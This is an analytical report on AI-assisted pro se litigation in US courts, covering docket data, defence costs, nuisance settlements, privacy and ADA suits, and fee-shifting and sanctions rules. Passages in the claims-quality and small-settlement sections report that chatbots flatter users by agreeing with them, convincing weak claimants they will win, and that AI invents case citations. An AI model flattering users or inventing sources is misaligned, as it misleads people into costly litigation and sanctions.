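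Pro se cases took about as long to end as they did before the pandemic, but they generated more activity. The average pro se case filed in the second quarter of 2025 had 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days, compared with 16.9 before ChatGPT. The average rose from 16.4 to 24.3 in the simple categories and stayed at about 19 in the complex ones. A docket entry can be a motion, a response, a judge's order or a hearing date, so the count includes work by both sides and the court. The average for represented cases also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. Most of the increase came in 2025, which suggests that AI had little effect on litigation after filing during the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

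The mix of outcomes changed only slightly.

| How pro se cases that ended within 180 days were resolved | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Pro se party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Pro se party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Early settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500. The total number of cases roughly doubled, from 2,000 to just over 4,000. If the kinds of cases people brought before ChatGPT still end the same way, about 25 percent of the additional cases settled early, compared with 20 percent of the earlier ones, and about 65 percent were dismissed, compared with 60 percent. Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of pro se claims has not detectably changed.

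### Whether the claims got weaker

*The New Pro Se* seems to contradict this. Among finished cases that were not on court forms, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the AI-flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the others. Flagged cases also ended earlier, with 48 percent over before the defendant answered the complaint, compared with 39 percent of the others. Plaintiffs who reached a judgment won 6 percent of the time in flagged cases and 8 percent in the others, but only 47 flagged cases got that far, too few to make the difference meaningful.

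The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Shah and Levy compare all pro se cases before and after ChatGPT, while *The New Pro Se* compares flagged with unflagged complaints filed since. Flagged complaints made up about 18 percent of the finished cases in the second comparison. If judges dismiss them 7.5 points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about 1.3 points. That change would be too small to distinguish from quarterly variation. Shah and Levy did find that the dismissal rate rose three points, but they treat it as stable.

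Part of the gap may also be an artifact of timing. *The New Pro Se* includes only cases that had ended, without tracking each for the same length of time, and AI-flagged complaints are on average more recent. For example, flagged and unflagged complaints might fare identically, with half dismissed after four months and half settled after fourteen. If most of the flagged ones were ten months old, nearly all of those that had ended would be dismissals. The paper includes a caveat that unfinished cases could distort its results. Applying Shah and Levy's 180-day window to the flagged complaints would show how much of the gap remains.

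Even if some of it survives, it is not clear that the claims are worse. First-time plaintiffs are more common among flagged complaints, and they may make more mistakes. A chatbot may also have written a poor complaint about a sound claim. *The New Pro Se* points out that chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a plaintiff with a weak claim may not know it is weak. She would then be suing because she expected to win, not to extract a settlement from a claim she knew to be hopeless.

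Lawyers could help to distinguish these explanations by reading the complaints without knowing which ones a detector had flagged. By judging the facts behind each complaint, they could separate weak claims from badly written ones. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who did not work on *Detection Objection*, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality."

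### The models' predictions

Nobody can yet test the predictions that cheap filing alone would leave settlement payments unchanged and that making cases cheap to continue would push nuisance settlements towards the cost of a full defence. Federal dockets record that a case settled, but not for how much. A $500 payment to get rid of a false claim therefore looks the same in the data as a $50,000 payment that the company owed.

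The evidence is mixed on whether AI has made it easier to continue a lawsuit. The models predict that pro se litigants will oppose more motions and carry on until a judge rules. Busier dockets in the simple case categories fit this prediction well. But the cases end as quickly as before, and AI-flagged cases more often end before the defendant has answered. One explanation is that AI has made documents easier to produce but has not helped litigants survive a motion to dismiss. An early dismissal can still be expensive for the defendant, who may have to pay a lawyer to write the motion.

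In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, defendants should settle nuisance suits before paying for a response. If AI-flagged complaints included an unusual number of such suits, more of them should end early without a dismissal. The figures in *The New Pro Se* imply that between 10 and 11 percent of finished cases ended this way among both flagged and other pro se complaints. They give no sign that AI-drafted complaints lead to more quick payments, but the category also includes withdrawals and other endings, and the flagged group contains only 406 finished cases.

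Bebchuk's model predicts that when many more claimants are bluffing, defendants will offer less and settle less often. But the share of pro se cases that settled early rose. Either the new claimants are not much weaker than the old ones, or defendants have not adjusted to them yet, or defendants settle because pro se litigants have become more expensive to fight. The rise is also hard to reconcile with Katz's model, which predicts fewer settlements and no increase in fake claims where fakers were already common. A better test would be whether represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases now settle less often.

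Represented cases now generate about 23 percent more docket entries, which is what the arms-race account predicts if lawyers on both sides use cheaper drafting to write more. Testing Thompson's prediction of more trials will require a longer window, since few cases reach trial within six months.

Many AI-flagged complaints come from people who do not appear to have sued before. This is the most useful finding for a repeat defendant, because these people are unlikely to have heard that it refuses to settle weak claims.

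## What defendants, insurers and lawyers report

Court files lack figures for what defendants paid to settle and what their lawyers charged, and few defendants publish them. Most public accounts come from law firms that sell legal defence or from business groups that want the law changed. These accounts are better evidence of how legal work has changed than of how common the problem is.

### What these cases cost to defend

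Fisher Phillips, a law firm that defends employers, counted 4,100 employment suits by people without lawyers in 2024 and 6,400 in 2025. It reports a 49 percent increase, though the increase between those figures is 56 percent, and it does not explain how it counted. *The Rise of AI Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation*, by Baker Donelson, another firm that defends employers, cites a count of federal cases by Lex Machina, which sells court data. In that count, the number of pro se plaintiffs rose from 2,052 in 2021 to 4,388 in 2025.

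Kristin White, a Fisher Phillips partner, says defending an AI-assisted pro se case costs 10 to 15 percent more than defending a typical employment claim (Strom 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*). The increase over earlier pro se cases is larger, because those were cheap to defend. Courts often dismissed them early, and few of the plaintiffs made more work than a good lawyer would have.

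Lawyers who spoke to the news site Futurism, most of them anonymously, gave much higher figures (Dupré, *Absurd AI-Powered Lawsuits Are Causing Chaos in Courts, Attorneys Say*). One described a dispute that would once have cost a client about $2,000 but ended up costing over $20,000. Another said the cost of a $5,000 case passed $70,000. The insurer Nippon Life claims that a single litigant cost it $300,000. People remember their worst cases, so these figures indicate the high end of what a suit can cost rather than the average.

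Most of the extra expense comes after the complaint. One Fisher Phillips lawyer filed an answer and received a seven-page motion attacking it within 30 minutes. Minh Vu, who defends businesses at the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, told Strom that her opponents replied to filings within an hour. She explained that a plaintiff's lawyer files the motions most likely to work, because each one takes time, while a litigant with a chatbot can contest everything. Her team of five partners had handled only about four such cases, but her explanation matches the models in which continuing a suit costs the plaintiff little.

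AI mistakes add to the defendant's legal bill because someone has to look up every case the plaintiff cites. Better AI has not removed that work. In Bradley's *Jonathan Kolodziej Quoted in National Mortgage News on Rise of AI-Generated Lawsuits* (2026), Kolodziej, who represents mortgage servicers (companies that collect loan payments and handle foreclosures), says invented cases have become less common. His side now has to explain why a real case does not mean what the borrower thinks. He sees little change in who wins.

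In the running example, when the suit is cheap to continue, the company settles for $8,000 if a full defence costs $15,000. A 15 percent increase in the defence cost would raise the settlement to $9,125, but a tenfold increase would raise it only to $10,200, because the company could always end the suit by paying the $20,000 demanded. Steeply rising defence costs therefore give a claimant much more leverage when she demands a large sum.

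### Why small settlements are harder to reach

Many of these claimants ask for large sums. Fisher Phillips tells companies that the nuisance value of pro se suits has increased. But White says a nuisance settlement is hardly an option any more, because these plaintiffs want hundreds of thousands of dollars. Baker Donelson also finds small settlements harder to get, and blames chatbots that tell users what they want to hear.

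Both statements can be true. Suppose a chatbot persuades the claimant in the running example that she has an 80 percent chance of winning her $20,000, when the true figure is 3 percent. If continuing costs her $200, she will reject any offer below $15,800. The company will pay at most $15,600, so the case goes on, even though the company would have paid several thousand dollars to end it.

Court data only partly support this account. Lex Machina found that 29 percent of pro se federal employment cases that ended between 2023 and 2025 settled, compared with 77 percent of cases in which the plaintiff had a lawyer. Defendants won more than 40 times as often as plaintiffs. But the settlement rate for pro se plaintiffs may have been just as low before AI, and Shah and Levy found a small increase in early settlements across all pro se cases.

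Fisher Phillips describes one case in which the volume of a filing seems to have increased the settlement. A pro se plaintiff filed a memorandum of more than 40 pages with hundreds of pages of evidence. The judge persuaded the plaintiff to settle, which spared the employer the cost of a reply, and the amount was unusual for a pro se case. The firm doesn't give the sum or enough detail to judge the quality of the evidence.

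### Whether defence is getting cheaper too

The forecast for nuisance suits depends on whether defendants' costs fall along with claimants'. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright polled more than 400 US general counsel and in-house litigation staff in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (2026) reports that 64 percent were using customised generative AI, up three points in a year. In-house lawyers earn salaries, so their employer keeps any time they save, but the published results cover only the use of AI and not the savings from it.

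Insurers pay for much of the defence work in injury and property cases, and their bills are still rising. CLM, an association for insurance claims and litigation managers, commissioned a survey of claims executives in 2026. About 76 percent said average legal costs per litigated file had risen over the past three years, the same share as in 2023. CLM's summary doesn't give the sample size, but the percentages suggest about 60 to 70 answers per question. For example, 59.4, 63.8 and 68.1 percent match 41, 44 and 47 answers out of 69.

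These executives worry more about AI in the hands of plaintiffs' lawyers than about people suing alone. Sixty-eight percent said that a growing share of their claimants had lawyers. Their answers therefore provide little evidence about pro se suits, but they help explain why AI has not made defence noticeably cheaper. Insurers mostly pay outside lawyers by the hour, so a firm that drafts a motion in half the time earns half as much for it. Nearly 79 percent of the executives had not agreed to pay for any AI tools their outside lawyers use, and none thought that insurers should. About half said that those lawyers had rarely or never raised the subject.

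None of these reports describes a saving anywhere near the three-quarters that the company in the running example would need to offset free drafting.

### Website accessibility suits

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires businesses open to the public to be accessible to disabled people. Many ADA lawsuits allege that a website does not work with the screen-reading software that blind people use. Under the federal law, a private plaintiff can win an order to fix the problem and payment of legal fees, but not damages. Some states also allow damages. The main award is therefore often the legal fee, which goes to the lawyer.

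High-volume plaintiffs dominated ADA litigation long before AI. Koya, writing for the University of Cincinnati Law Review, cites the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which counted 103,172 ADA suits filed between 2009 and 2023. People who sued at least eight times a year brought over 80 percent of them, often with template complaints. Koya puts the average settlement at $10,000 to $25,000, citing a company that sells compliance services. Many of the claims may be sound, since a template complaint can accurately describe a website that a blind customer cannot use.

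Seyfarth, which defends businesses in these cases, searches news-service records of federal suits and checks the results by hand. Launey and Vu (2026) report 3,255 website suits in 2022, 2,452 in 2024 and 3,117 in 2025. The 2025 total was 27 percent higher than the year before but still below that of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Launey and Vu attribute the rebound mostly to lawyers new to the field, and note that a plaintiff can find a faulty website without leaving home. Filings doubled in Florida but fell by a third in New York, where federal judges had begun to demand more evidence that the plaintiff was harmed. Some of the New York cases moved to state courts, which the count leaves out.

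AI use is more evident among people who sue without a lawyer. *Federal Pro Se ADA Title III And FHA Lawsuit Numbers Surge* (Vu, 2025) reports that pro se ADA suits against businesses, over buildings as well as websites, rose from an average of 148 a month in 2024 to 207 in the first nine months of 2025, and that pro se housing discrimination suits rose from 35 to 59. Vu says most of the pro se litigants her firm, Seyfarth, meets use AI, judging by invented citations and by briefs that arrive faster than anyone could type them. Seyfarth's count of all ADA suits against businesses nevertheless fell slightly, from 8,800 in 2024 to 8,667 in 2025. The firm used different databases for the pro se and total counts, but if the counts are comparable, suits filed by lawyers declined.

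A plaintiff who sues without a lawyer has no legal fees to recover and, unless state law offers damages, can win only the repair. Some presumably want the repair. The others can gain only what the business will pay to avoid defending itself, and Vu advises businesses not to pay.

### Online privacy suits

Pro se plaintiffs can seek much more under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 law aimed at telephone wiretaps. It allows $5,000 per violation without proof of harm. One section covers pen registers, devices that record which numbers a telephone dials, and plaintiffs argue that it also covers the advertising and analytics software on ordinary websites. *SB 690* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to limit these suits, calls the pen-register section a "poster child for abusive lawsuits" and says that businesses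 generally settle in haste.

The bill's sponsor, a business group called the Alliance for Legal Fairness, says the number of suits grew from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 eighteen months later, and that there were also tens of thousands of demand letters. The Alliance was campaigning for the bill, but an insurer's records also suggest that the law is used heavily. Coalition, which insures companies against cyber risks, reports that 72 percent of its privacy claims cited CIPA.

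Most of the suits come from a small group of law firms that use the same plaintiffs repeatedly. According to the Alliance, one solo lawyer in Los Angeles targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento, with another lawyer as the plaintiff in every case. These firms need little help from AI because anyone can copy an existing complaint about a piece of tracking software. ZwillGen's *Privacy Lawsuits and Demands* (2026), from a firm that defends such claims, argues that a shortage of clients limited the number of suits. Pro se plaintiffs represent themselves, so their suits don't depend on a lawyer finding a client.

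ZwillGen's main example is a Californian who sends companies a demand letter with a draft complaint attached. The firm infers from the number and similarity of his documents that AI wrote them. This is weak evidence, because film companies and debt collectors produced identical complaints for years without AI. His speed is stronger evidence, since he once answered a motion in less than a day with 12 pages of argument, citations and exhibits.

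His court record also shows why nobody can say what such a business earns. Duane Morris' *Central District of California Declares Serial CIPA Plaintiff a Vexatious Litigant* (2026) describes a judge's review of at least 29 proceedings the plaintiff had started since 2021, all but one without a lawyer. Nearly all ended at the pleading stage, often because he dropped the case after the defendant moved to dismiss. The only recovery on record was a $3,000 arbitration award. The judge nevertheless concluded that he sued to force settlements, which would normally be private. A $2,000 settlement would cover the court fees for nearly five federal suits.

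Demands start at about $20,000, according to the Alliance. The bill's author, Senator Caballero, spoke of small businesses that could afford "a couple thousand dollars" but not a lawsuit. In KPBS's *Waves of lawsuits and internet tracking* (2026), the owner of an electrical company said most lawyers would want a $30,000 deposit to defend her. If settlements are typically close to Caballero's figure, businesses pay far less than half the cost of a defence. Either they bargain well or ending the suit costs less than the deposit, as with the cheapest patent licences.

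Privacy advocates defend the law. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told KPBS that many small businesses technically break it, though without serious consequences. But women also used it to sue over a period-tracking app that they accused of selling their data. Rosenberg wanted to exempt small businesses and keep the right to sue companies like Meta.

The legislature instead let only the state's attorney general sue a private business over its website under the pen-register section, according to Fenwick's description of the final bill. GovBuddy's *SB 690* lists the bill as signed. In the models, defendants then have no reason to pay private plaintiffs, who can no longer win an award under that section. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites testimony that pen-register claims made up about two-thirds of active privacy litigation, so the total should fall sharply unless plaintiffs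 switch to the older wiretapping section, which the bill did not change. The Californian's suit before that judge already relied on the wiretapping section.

### How defendants respond

Defence lawyers mostly recommend deciding early whether a claim has merit. Mohamed and Curran (2026), in *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, advise companies to investigate every claim, settle the sound ones efficiently and stop automatically paying the rest. They warn against treating AI use as a sign that a claim is baseless. Investigation makes the first response more expensive, but it helps a defendant like the one in Bebchuk's model, who offers every claimant the same amount because it cannot tell strong claims from weak ones.

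Checking a claim can be cheap in privacy cases. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg asks the claimant for the browser's log of what the website transmitted during the visit. Some logs come from an older version of the site or from another company's site. It is harder to get this kind of factual evidence from a chatbot than to get a legal argument.

A defendant that refuses to pay weak claims lowers the claimant's chance of a settlement but doesn't change either side's costs. ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* argues that a company known to settle will pay more in the long run. Law firms that advise clients to refuse earn more when those clients fight, but models of repeat defendants support the advice for a large company that can recognise weak claims. A plumber who expects to be sued only once has no reason to build a reputation for refusing to settle.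 But Barnes & Thornburg points out that a business that settles without changing its website may face the same claim from another law firm six months later.

Many companies still pay because they decide that settling is cheaper than fighting, according to a lawyer for the publisher that obtained the ruling against the Californian. Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software, cites him.

Early motions to dismiss reduce the cost of the whole defence but not of the first response. Baker Donelson recommends checking for missed deadlines and for plaintiffs who never filed the required complaint with a government agency, because better writing cannot fix either problem. If the company's $8,000 response in the running example includes a motion that ends six in ten weak suits, the average cost of a whole defence falls from $15,000 to $10,800. When plaintiffs can continue a suit cheaply, the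 settlement then falls from $8,000 to $5,900, as long as the motion stops only suits that would have lost anyway.

Fisher Phillips also suggests being ready to take pro se cases to trial, where AI is less help. In the models, this raises the claimant's continuation cost. In the running example, her threat to continue stops being credible once that cost passes $600. The tactic works only on claimants who know their odds, because someone who believes she has an 80 percent chance of winning will want the trial.

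### Claimants who could not find a lawyer

Nan Zhong, the Google manager who sued universities over his son's rejection, first approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations. None took the case, some because they did not want to fight institutions with far greater resources and others because they feared threats. He told Law360 that AI helped him find errors in his opponents' filings and answer their threats to make him pay their fees. In August 2026 a judge partly denied a motion to dismiss one of the suits, which allowed some claims to continue but did not establish discrimination. Zhong would probably not have brought those claims without AI.

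Judges have been more cautious. Dupré quotes one who dismissed a pro se case whose arguments were muddled and apparently written by AI, but who thought the technology might eventually help people bring "meritorious cases to the courts". He warned that a chatbot asked to oppose a motion will write an opposition even if the law doesn't support one. Jennifer Gundlach, who directs a Hofstra University programme for self-represented litigants, has seen people succeed with AI, especially when they also had informed guidance.

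Kolodziej's complaint about mortgage suits is indirect evidence that AI makes filings clearer. He said courts could easily reject a claim that was "chicken scratch", but a plausible-looking one takes more work. Clearer filings also help a borrower whose servicer really has made a mistake. Defence lawyers have little reason to publicise those cases, and if the company pays after one clear letter, there may be no lawsuit to count.

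Drafting with AI can also cause a plaintiff to lose a good claim. James Tyminski, an Ohio defence lawyer, told Law360 about a woman his firm opposed, who filed five or six very long amended complaints that he thinks AI helped her write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski believes she would have recovered something if she'd had a lawyer.

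## Fee shifting and sanctions

Fee shifting makes the losing party pay some or all of the winner's costs, which removes a defendant's main reason to settle a weak claim. In theory, it is very effective against claimants with money to lose, but it does little against those who cannot pay or who can drop the suit before they owe any costs.

### The running example under the English rule

In the version of the example where AI makes it cheap to continue, the claimant's threat is credible under the American rule and the company settles for $8,000. Under the English rule, she would have a 97 percent chance of having to pay both her own $200 and the company's $15,000. Her expected award is still $600, so once she has filed, her claim is worth

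$600 − 0.97 × ($200 + $15,000) = −$14,144.

She would drop the suit rather than go on, and the company knows it.

This assumes that she could pay the bill. If she expects to pay only a share r of the company's costs, the claim is worth

$600 − 0.97 × ($200 + $15,000r),

which stays positive as long as r is below about 2.8 percent. In other words, she gives up only if she expects to owe the company more than about $419. Someone with a house or savings will expect that. Someone who is judgment-proof will not.

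The share r also depends on the courts. Suppose judges make losers pay in one case out of ten, the orders cover half of the winner's costs, and winners collect half of what the judges order. Then r is 2.5 percent, and the threat is still credible. Rosenberg and Shavell note that even in Britain, winners usually recover less than they spent.

The English rule leaves the company slightly worse off against a judgment-proof claimant. The company collects nothing if it wins and owes her $200 more if it loses, so the settlement rises from $8,000 to $8,006.

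Cheaper defence work weakens the rule too. If AI cuts the cost of the whole defence to $1,500, the claimant's threat is credible as long as she expects to pay less than 28 percent of that. Thompson similarly argues that lower legal costs make claimants who expect to lose more willing to go to trial, because those costs are all they stand to lose. Under his formulas, though, a claimant who rates her chances lower than the defendant does can always find a settlement that suits both sides, so cheaper litigation matters for her mainly because it makes her threat credible.

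### Dropping the suit before the bill arrives

Rosenberg and Shavell concluded that nuisance suits would disappear under the English rule. Their result depends on treating a claimant who withdraws as the loser. If she has to pay for the company's response when she drops the suit, responding costs the company nothing, so it has no reason to settle and she has no reason to file. If she can withdraw for free, responding would still cost the company $8,000, so it settles for $4,000 as before.

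English courts normally make a claimant who withdraws pay the defendant's costs up to that point. In US federal courts, Rule 41 generally lets a claimant withdraw without permission until the defendant files an answer or a motion for summary judgment. The claimant keeps that right after the defendant files a motion to dismiss, which may have cost thousands of dollars. The Californian who sued repeatedly over online privacy often dropped his cases at this stage.

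The table gives the settlement for different values of r. It assumes that the split is equal and that, as in Rosenberg and Shavell's model, the company has to respond before the claimant decides whether to continue.

| Share of its costs the company can collect | Settlement if she must pay when she withdraws | Settlement if she can withdraw for free |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8,006 | $8,006 |
| 2% | $7,715 | $7,715 |
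| 10% | $3,200 | $4,000 |
| 40% | $800 | $4,000 |
| 100% | no suit | $4,000 |

In the first two rows she would go on to judgment, so the rule on withdrawal makes no difference. In the other rows she is bluffing. At 10 percent, responding costs the company $7,200 after what it can collect, and withdrawing costs her $800, so they settle for $3,200, halfway between payments of $7,200 and −$800.

If a claimant can withdraw without paying the company's costs, her wealth does not affect whether filing is worthwhile. If she has to pay them when she withdraws, filing with AI is still worthwhile as long as the company can collect less than about 45 percent of its costs. When she had to hire a lawyer and filing cost her $3,405, the same rule would have deterred her if the company could collect just over 7 percent. Courts therefore have to enforce cost awards much more effectively to deter a claimant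 who files with AI than one who has to hire a lawyer.

### Shifting fees by margin of victory

Under the English rule, the loser pays the winner's legal costs whether the case was close or hopeless. Bebchuk and Chang (1996), in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, look for a better rule when claimants cannot be sure of the outcome. They find that under both the American and the English rule, people may bring frivolous suits when litigation is cheap relative to the amount at stake, and may not bring sound ones when it is expensive. AI makes the first problem more likely by lowering the cost of litigation.

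An alternative fee-shifting rule makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees only if the court finds the case lopsided. A claimant who loses badly probably knew that her claim was weak, while one who loses narrowly probably had good reason to sue. The rule therefore uses what claimants know about their own cases before they file.

Suppose a judge would find a loss lopsided 80 percent of the time when the claim had a 3 percent chance of winning, but only 10 percent of the time when it had a 45 percent chance. The table gives the value of each claim after filing, assuming the company can collect its costs in full.

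| Chance of winning $20,000 | American rule | English rule | Fees only after a lopsided loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $400 | −$14,144 | −$11,240 |
| 45% | $8,800 | $640 | $7,975 |

The English rule removes nearly all the value of the closer claim. The margin rule removes less than a tenth of it and deters the weak claim almost as strongly. But the two sides may spend more under the margin rule because they have to fight over the margin as well as the result. It also doesn't help the company if the claimant is judgment-proof or withdraws before a judge has assessed the case.

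*Optimal Fee-Shifting Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno, 2016) reaches a partly similar result in a model where both sides hold private evidence. The best rules in the model switch abruptly from one outcome to another as the evidence changes, and they do not affect how often the parties settle.

Delaware briefly allowed companies to adopt a much harsher rule. In 2014 the state's supreme court ruled that a fee-shifting bylaw was enforceable, and several corporations then adopted such bylaws for shareholder suits. The legislature banned them the next year. *Optimal Fee Shifting Bylaws* (2016) argues for an intermediate rule that would encourage sound shareholder suits and discourage frivolous ones.

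### Florida's experiment with medical malpractice

Florida made the loser pay the winner's legal fees in medical malpractice suits over injuries that occurred between July 1980 and October 1985. Doctors had lobbied for the law. In 1983, a multimillion-dollar fee award against a Florida doctor made national news, and by 1985 doctors wanted the law repealed. The law excused insolvent losers, so it did not solve the problem of judgment-proof claimants.

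Malpractice insurers in Florida had to report every claim they closed, including those that never reached court. Edward Snyder and James Hughes used these reports in a 1990 study and again in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (Hughes and Snyder, 1995). *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (Helland and Yoon, 2014) studies the same question with more years of data and includes only claims whose injury and filing both occurred under the same fee rule.

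| Outcome | Hughes and Snyder: English rule | American rule | Helland and Yoon: English rule | American rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims dropped | 53.9% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 35.6% |
| Remaining claims settled | 87.6% | 81.1% | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| Trials won by the claimant | 21.6% | 11.4% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

The studies reached different conclusions about whether claimants dropped more claims under the English rule. Helland and Yoon found lower rates of dropped claims partly because they left out claims never filed in court. But when they added those claims and matched the earlier study's dates, they still found that claimants dropped fewer claims under the rule (49.6 percent, compared with 57.7 percent without it).

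The earlier and later work also differ on settlement. Judging by their figures, the share of all claims that courts decided fell from about 11 to 6 percent in the earlier work but rose from about 13 to 17 percent in the later. Helland and Yoon suggest that the results differ because their study counted summary judgments as trials and because the earlier work took some of its American-rule cases from the mid-1970s, when fewer cases settled anyway.

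Two studies, one by Snyder and Hughes and the other by Helland and Yoon, found that claimants who went to trial won more often under the English rule. Awards and settlements also rose, but comparing amounts between the two rules is difficult because the English rule may have changed which cases went to trial. Snyder and Hughes corrected for this with a statistical model that relies on strong assumptions. Helland and Yoon instead calculated upper and lower bounds. In their data, about a fifth of the cases tried under the English rule would have settled under the American rule. They didn't need to know which cases these were, because removing the fifth with the largest awards gives the lowest possible estimate for the remaining cases, and removing the fifth with the smallest awards gives the highest.

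By this method, the median award in cases that claimants won was between $335,000 and $685,000 under the English rule, compared with $225,000 under the American rule, in 2011 dollars. The range for the average award was too wide to show whether the average rose. The average settlement was $321,000 under the English rule and at most $268,000 for comparable cases under the American rule. The median settlement also appeared to rise, but by too little to rule out chance. The published version, *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule*, concludes that both the average and the median settlement increased.

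The method assumes that any case settled under the English rule would also settle under the American rule. Most theories imply this, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that settlement became more common under the English rule.

Larger settlements do not prove that the English rule removed weak claims. Average settlements could rise even if exactly the same people sued, because a defendant facing a strong claim should offer more when it risks paying the claimant's lawyers as well as its own. The higher success rate at trial is somewhat better evidence of stronger claims, though a change in which cases settled could also have produced it.

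Claimants also seem to have timed their lawsuits around the rule changes. Among people injured in 1984 who sued in 1985, filings jumped in August and September, just before Florida returned to the American rule. These claimants apparently wanted the English rule, as we would expect of people with strong claims. A smaller rush came before the English rule took effect in 1980, presumably from people who wanted to avoid it.

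Defendants' legal costs may have risen. The 1990 study found an increase of $13,214 per tried case and $7,632 per settled case, in 1980 dollars, but Helland and Yoon could not confirm either increase. The insurers recorded only claims that people made, so none of this work shows how many people the rule kept from claiming.

### Partial fee shifting in Alaska

Alaska is the only state with a general loser-pays rule, and it shifts only part of the winner's legal fees. Under its Civil Rule 82, a defendant who defeats a claim for money normally recovers 30 percent of its reasonable legal fees after a trial and 20 percent if the case ends without one. In theory, that should be more than enough to deter nuisance suits. If the claimant in the running example had to pay $4,500 of the company's $15,000 in fees, she would lose almost $4,000 on average by going on to judgment.

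For *Alaska's English Rule* (Di Pietro, Carns and Kelley, 1995), the Alaska Judicial Council, a state body, interviewed 161 randomly chosen experienced litigators and all the trial judges in Anchorage. The council was surprised to find that fee shifting played only a minor role in most cases. Courts ordered awards, and winners collected them, in only a small percentage of civil cases. When fee shifting did matter, its effects were complicated and often contradictory.

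*Rule 82 & Tort Reform* compared civil filings in Alaska's federal court with those in similar federal districts. Alaska had fewer filings than the national average, but no fewer than the comparison districts, and other measures did not differ significantly either. Rule 82 does not apply to many federal cases, such as those brought under federal law, so the comparison could easily have missed a small effect on weak state claims.

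The Manhattan Institute's *Common-Sense Justice in Alaska* defends the rule by pointing out that injury and similar suits make up 5 percent of the state's caseload, compared with nearly 10 percent in the rest of the country. But that share also depends on how many other cases a state has, and the institute says that family and probate cases make up a larger part of Alaska's caseload. The council's finding that defendants seldom collect fees from claimants offers a simpler explanation for the rule's small effect, since claimants then have little reason to fear being billed.

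### Patent cases and capped costs

US patent law lets a judge award legal fees in "exceptional" cases. Before 2014, according to Patently-O's *Octane as Creating Conflicts Between Lawyers and Clients* (2015), courts required clear and convincing evidence that a case was objectively frivolous and that the party who brought it knew this. The Supreme Court relaxed this test in *Octane Fitness v. ICON Health & Fitness*. A judge can now award fees if a case stands out for its weakness or for the unreasonable way a party litigated it. This standard comes close to Bebchuk and Chang's proposal.

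The effect of this decision on weak patent suits is hard to isolate because, two months later, the Supreme Court also made many software patents easier to invalidate, which should have discouraged some of the same claimants. The risk of a fee award has not driven patent assertion firms out of business, since the number of companies sued by patent owners that make no products grew in both 2024 and 2025. Such a firm can also put each patent in a separate company with no other assets, so that a defendant who wins a fee award would have nothing to collect.

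Patently-O also points out that lawyers have a duty to press any argument that isn't frivolous, but that such an argument can now leave the client paying the other side's legal fees.

England's Intellectual Property Enterprise Court makes the loser pay the winner's legal costs, but normally no more than £60,000 for the stage that decides liability and £30,000 for the stage that sets damages. Reformers introduced these caps alongside simpler procedures and a limit on damages, so changes in the court's caseload could not be attributed to the caps alone.

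In the running example, if the company could recover at most $1,000 in costs, the weak claimant would still lose $564 on average by going on to judgment, which would stop her from threatening it. Someone with a 60 percent chance of winning the same $20,000 would have a claim worth $11,520, compared with $5,920 if the company could recover all its costs. But the company would still bear $7,000 of its $8,000 response, and the weak claimant could still settle for $3,000 even if withdrawing cost her $1,000. A cap therefore protects people with good claims from ruin but leaves most of the nuisance value that comes from the cost of a first response.

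### Rule 11

Rule 11 is closer to a fine than to the English rule, because it penalises people for how they litigate and not simply for losing. From 1983 to 1993, federal judges had to sanction a lawyer or party they found had signed a baseless filing, often by ordering them to pay the opponent's legal fees. Rosenberg and Shavell were sceptical in 1985, observing that judges had been reluctant to punish claimants under the rule because a claimant can almost always find an arguably reasonable basis for a suit.

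Requests for sanctions soon led to litigation of their own. Studies also disagreed about whether sanctions fell disproportionately on civil rights claimants. Lawrence Marshall, Herbert Kritzer and Frances Zemans reported in 1992, from a survey of lawyers in three federal circuits, that civil rights cases made up about twice as large a share of sanctioned cases as of all filings. A year earlier, a study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, had concluded that judges did not apply the rule disproportionately to civil rights claimants who had lawyers. If the survey was right, the rule may have discouraged unusual but sound claims along with baseless ones.

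The 1993 version of Rule 11 made sanctions optional and limited them to what is needed to deter the conduct. Penalties normally go to the court, so they don't reduce the defendant's loss. A party who wants sanctions must also give the other side 21 days to withdraw the filing. This protects people who correct honest mistakes, but it also lets a nuisance claimant wait to see whether the defendant pays, then withdraw without penalty if it asks for sanctions instead.

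The rule applies to people without lawyers. Mohamed and Curran stress that pro se litigants have the same duty to check their facts and law, though courts often give them more latitude. They think a fee order can have some deterrent value even if the claimant cannot pay, and can inform later judges if she files similar claims. Such an order helps against a high-volume plaintiff but has little effect on someone who will sue only once.

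### Penalties for invented citations

Judges have recently used sanctions most visibly against people who cite cases that AI made up. Kaste (2026), in *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, reports a count by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. By April 2026, Charlotin had recorded more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts sanctioned people for AI-generated errors, about 800 of them in the United States. On one day, he learned of ten cases from ten different courts.

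The sanctions vary widely. Lawyers for Mike Lindell, the head of MyPillow, were fined $3,000 each. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. Nebraska's supreme court referred another lawyer for discipline after he denied using AI and blamed a draft uploaded by mistake.

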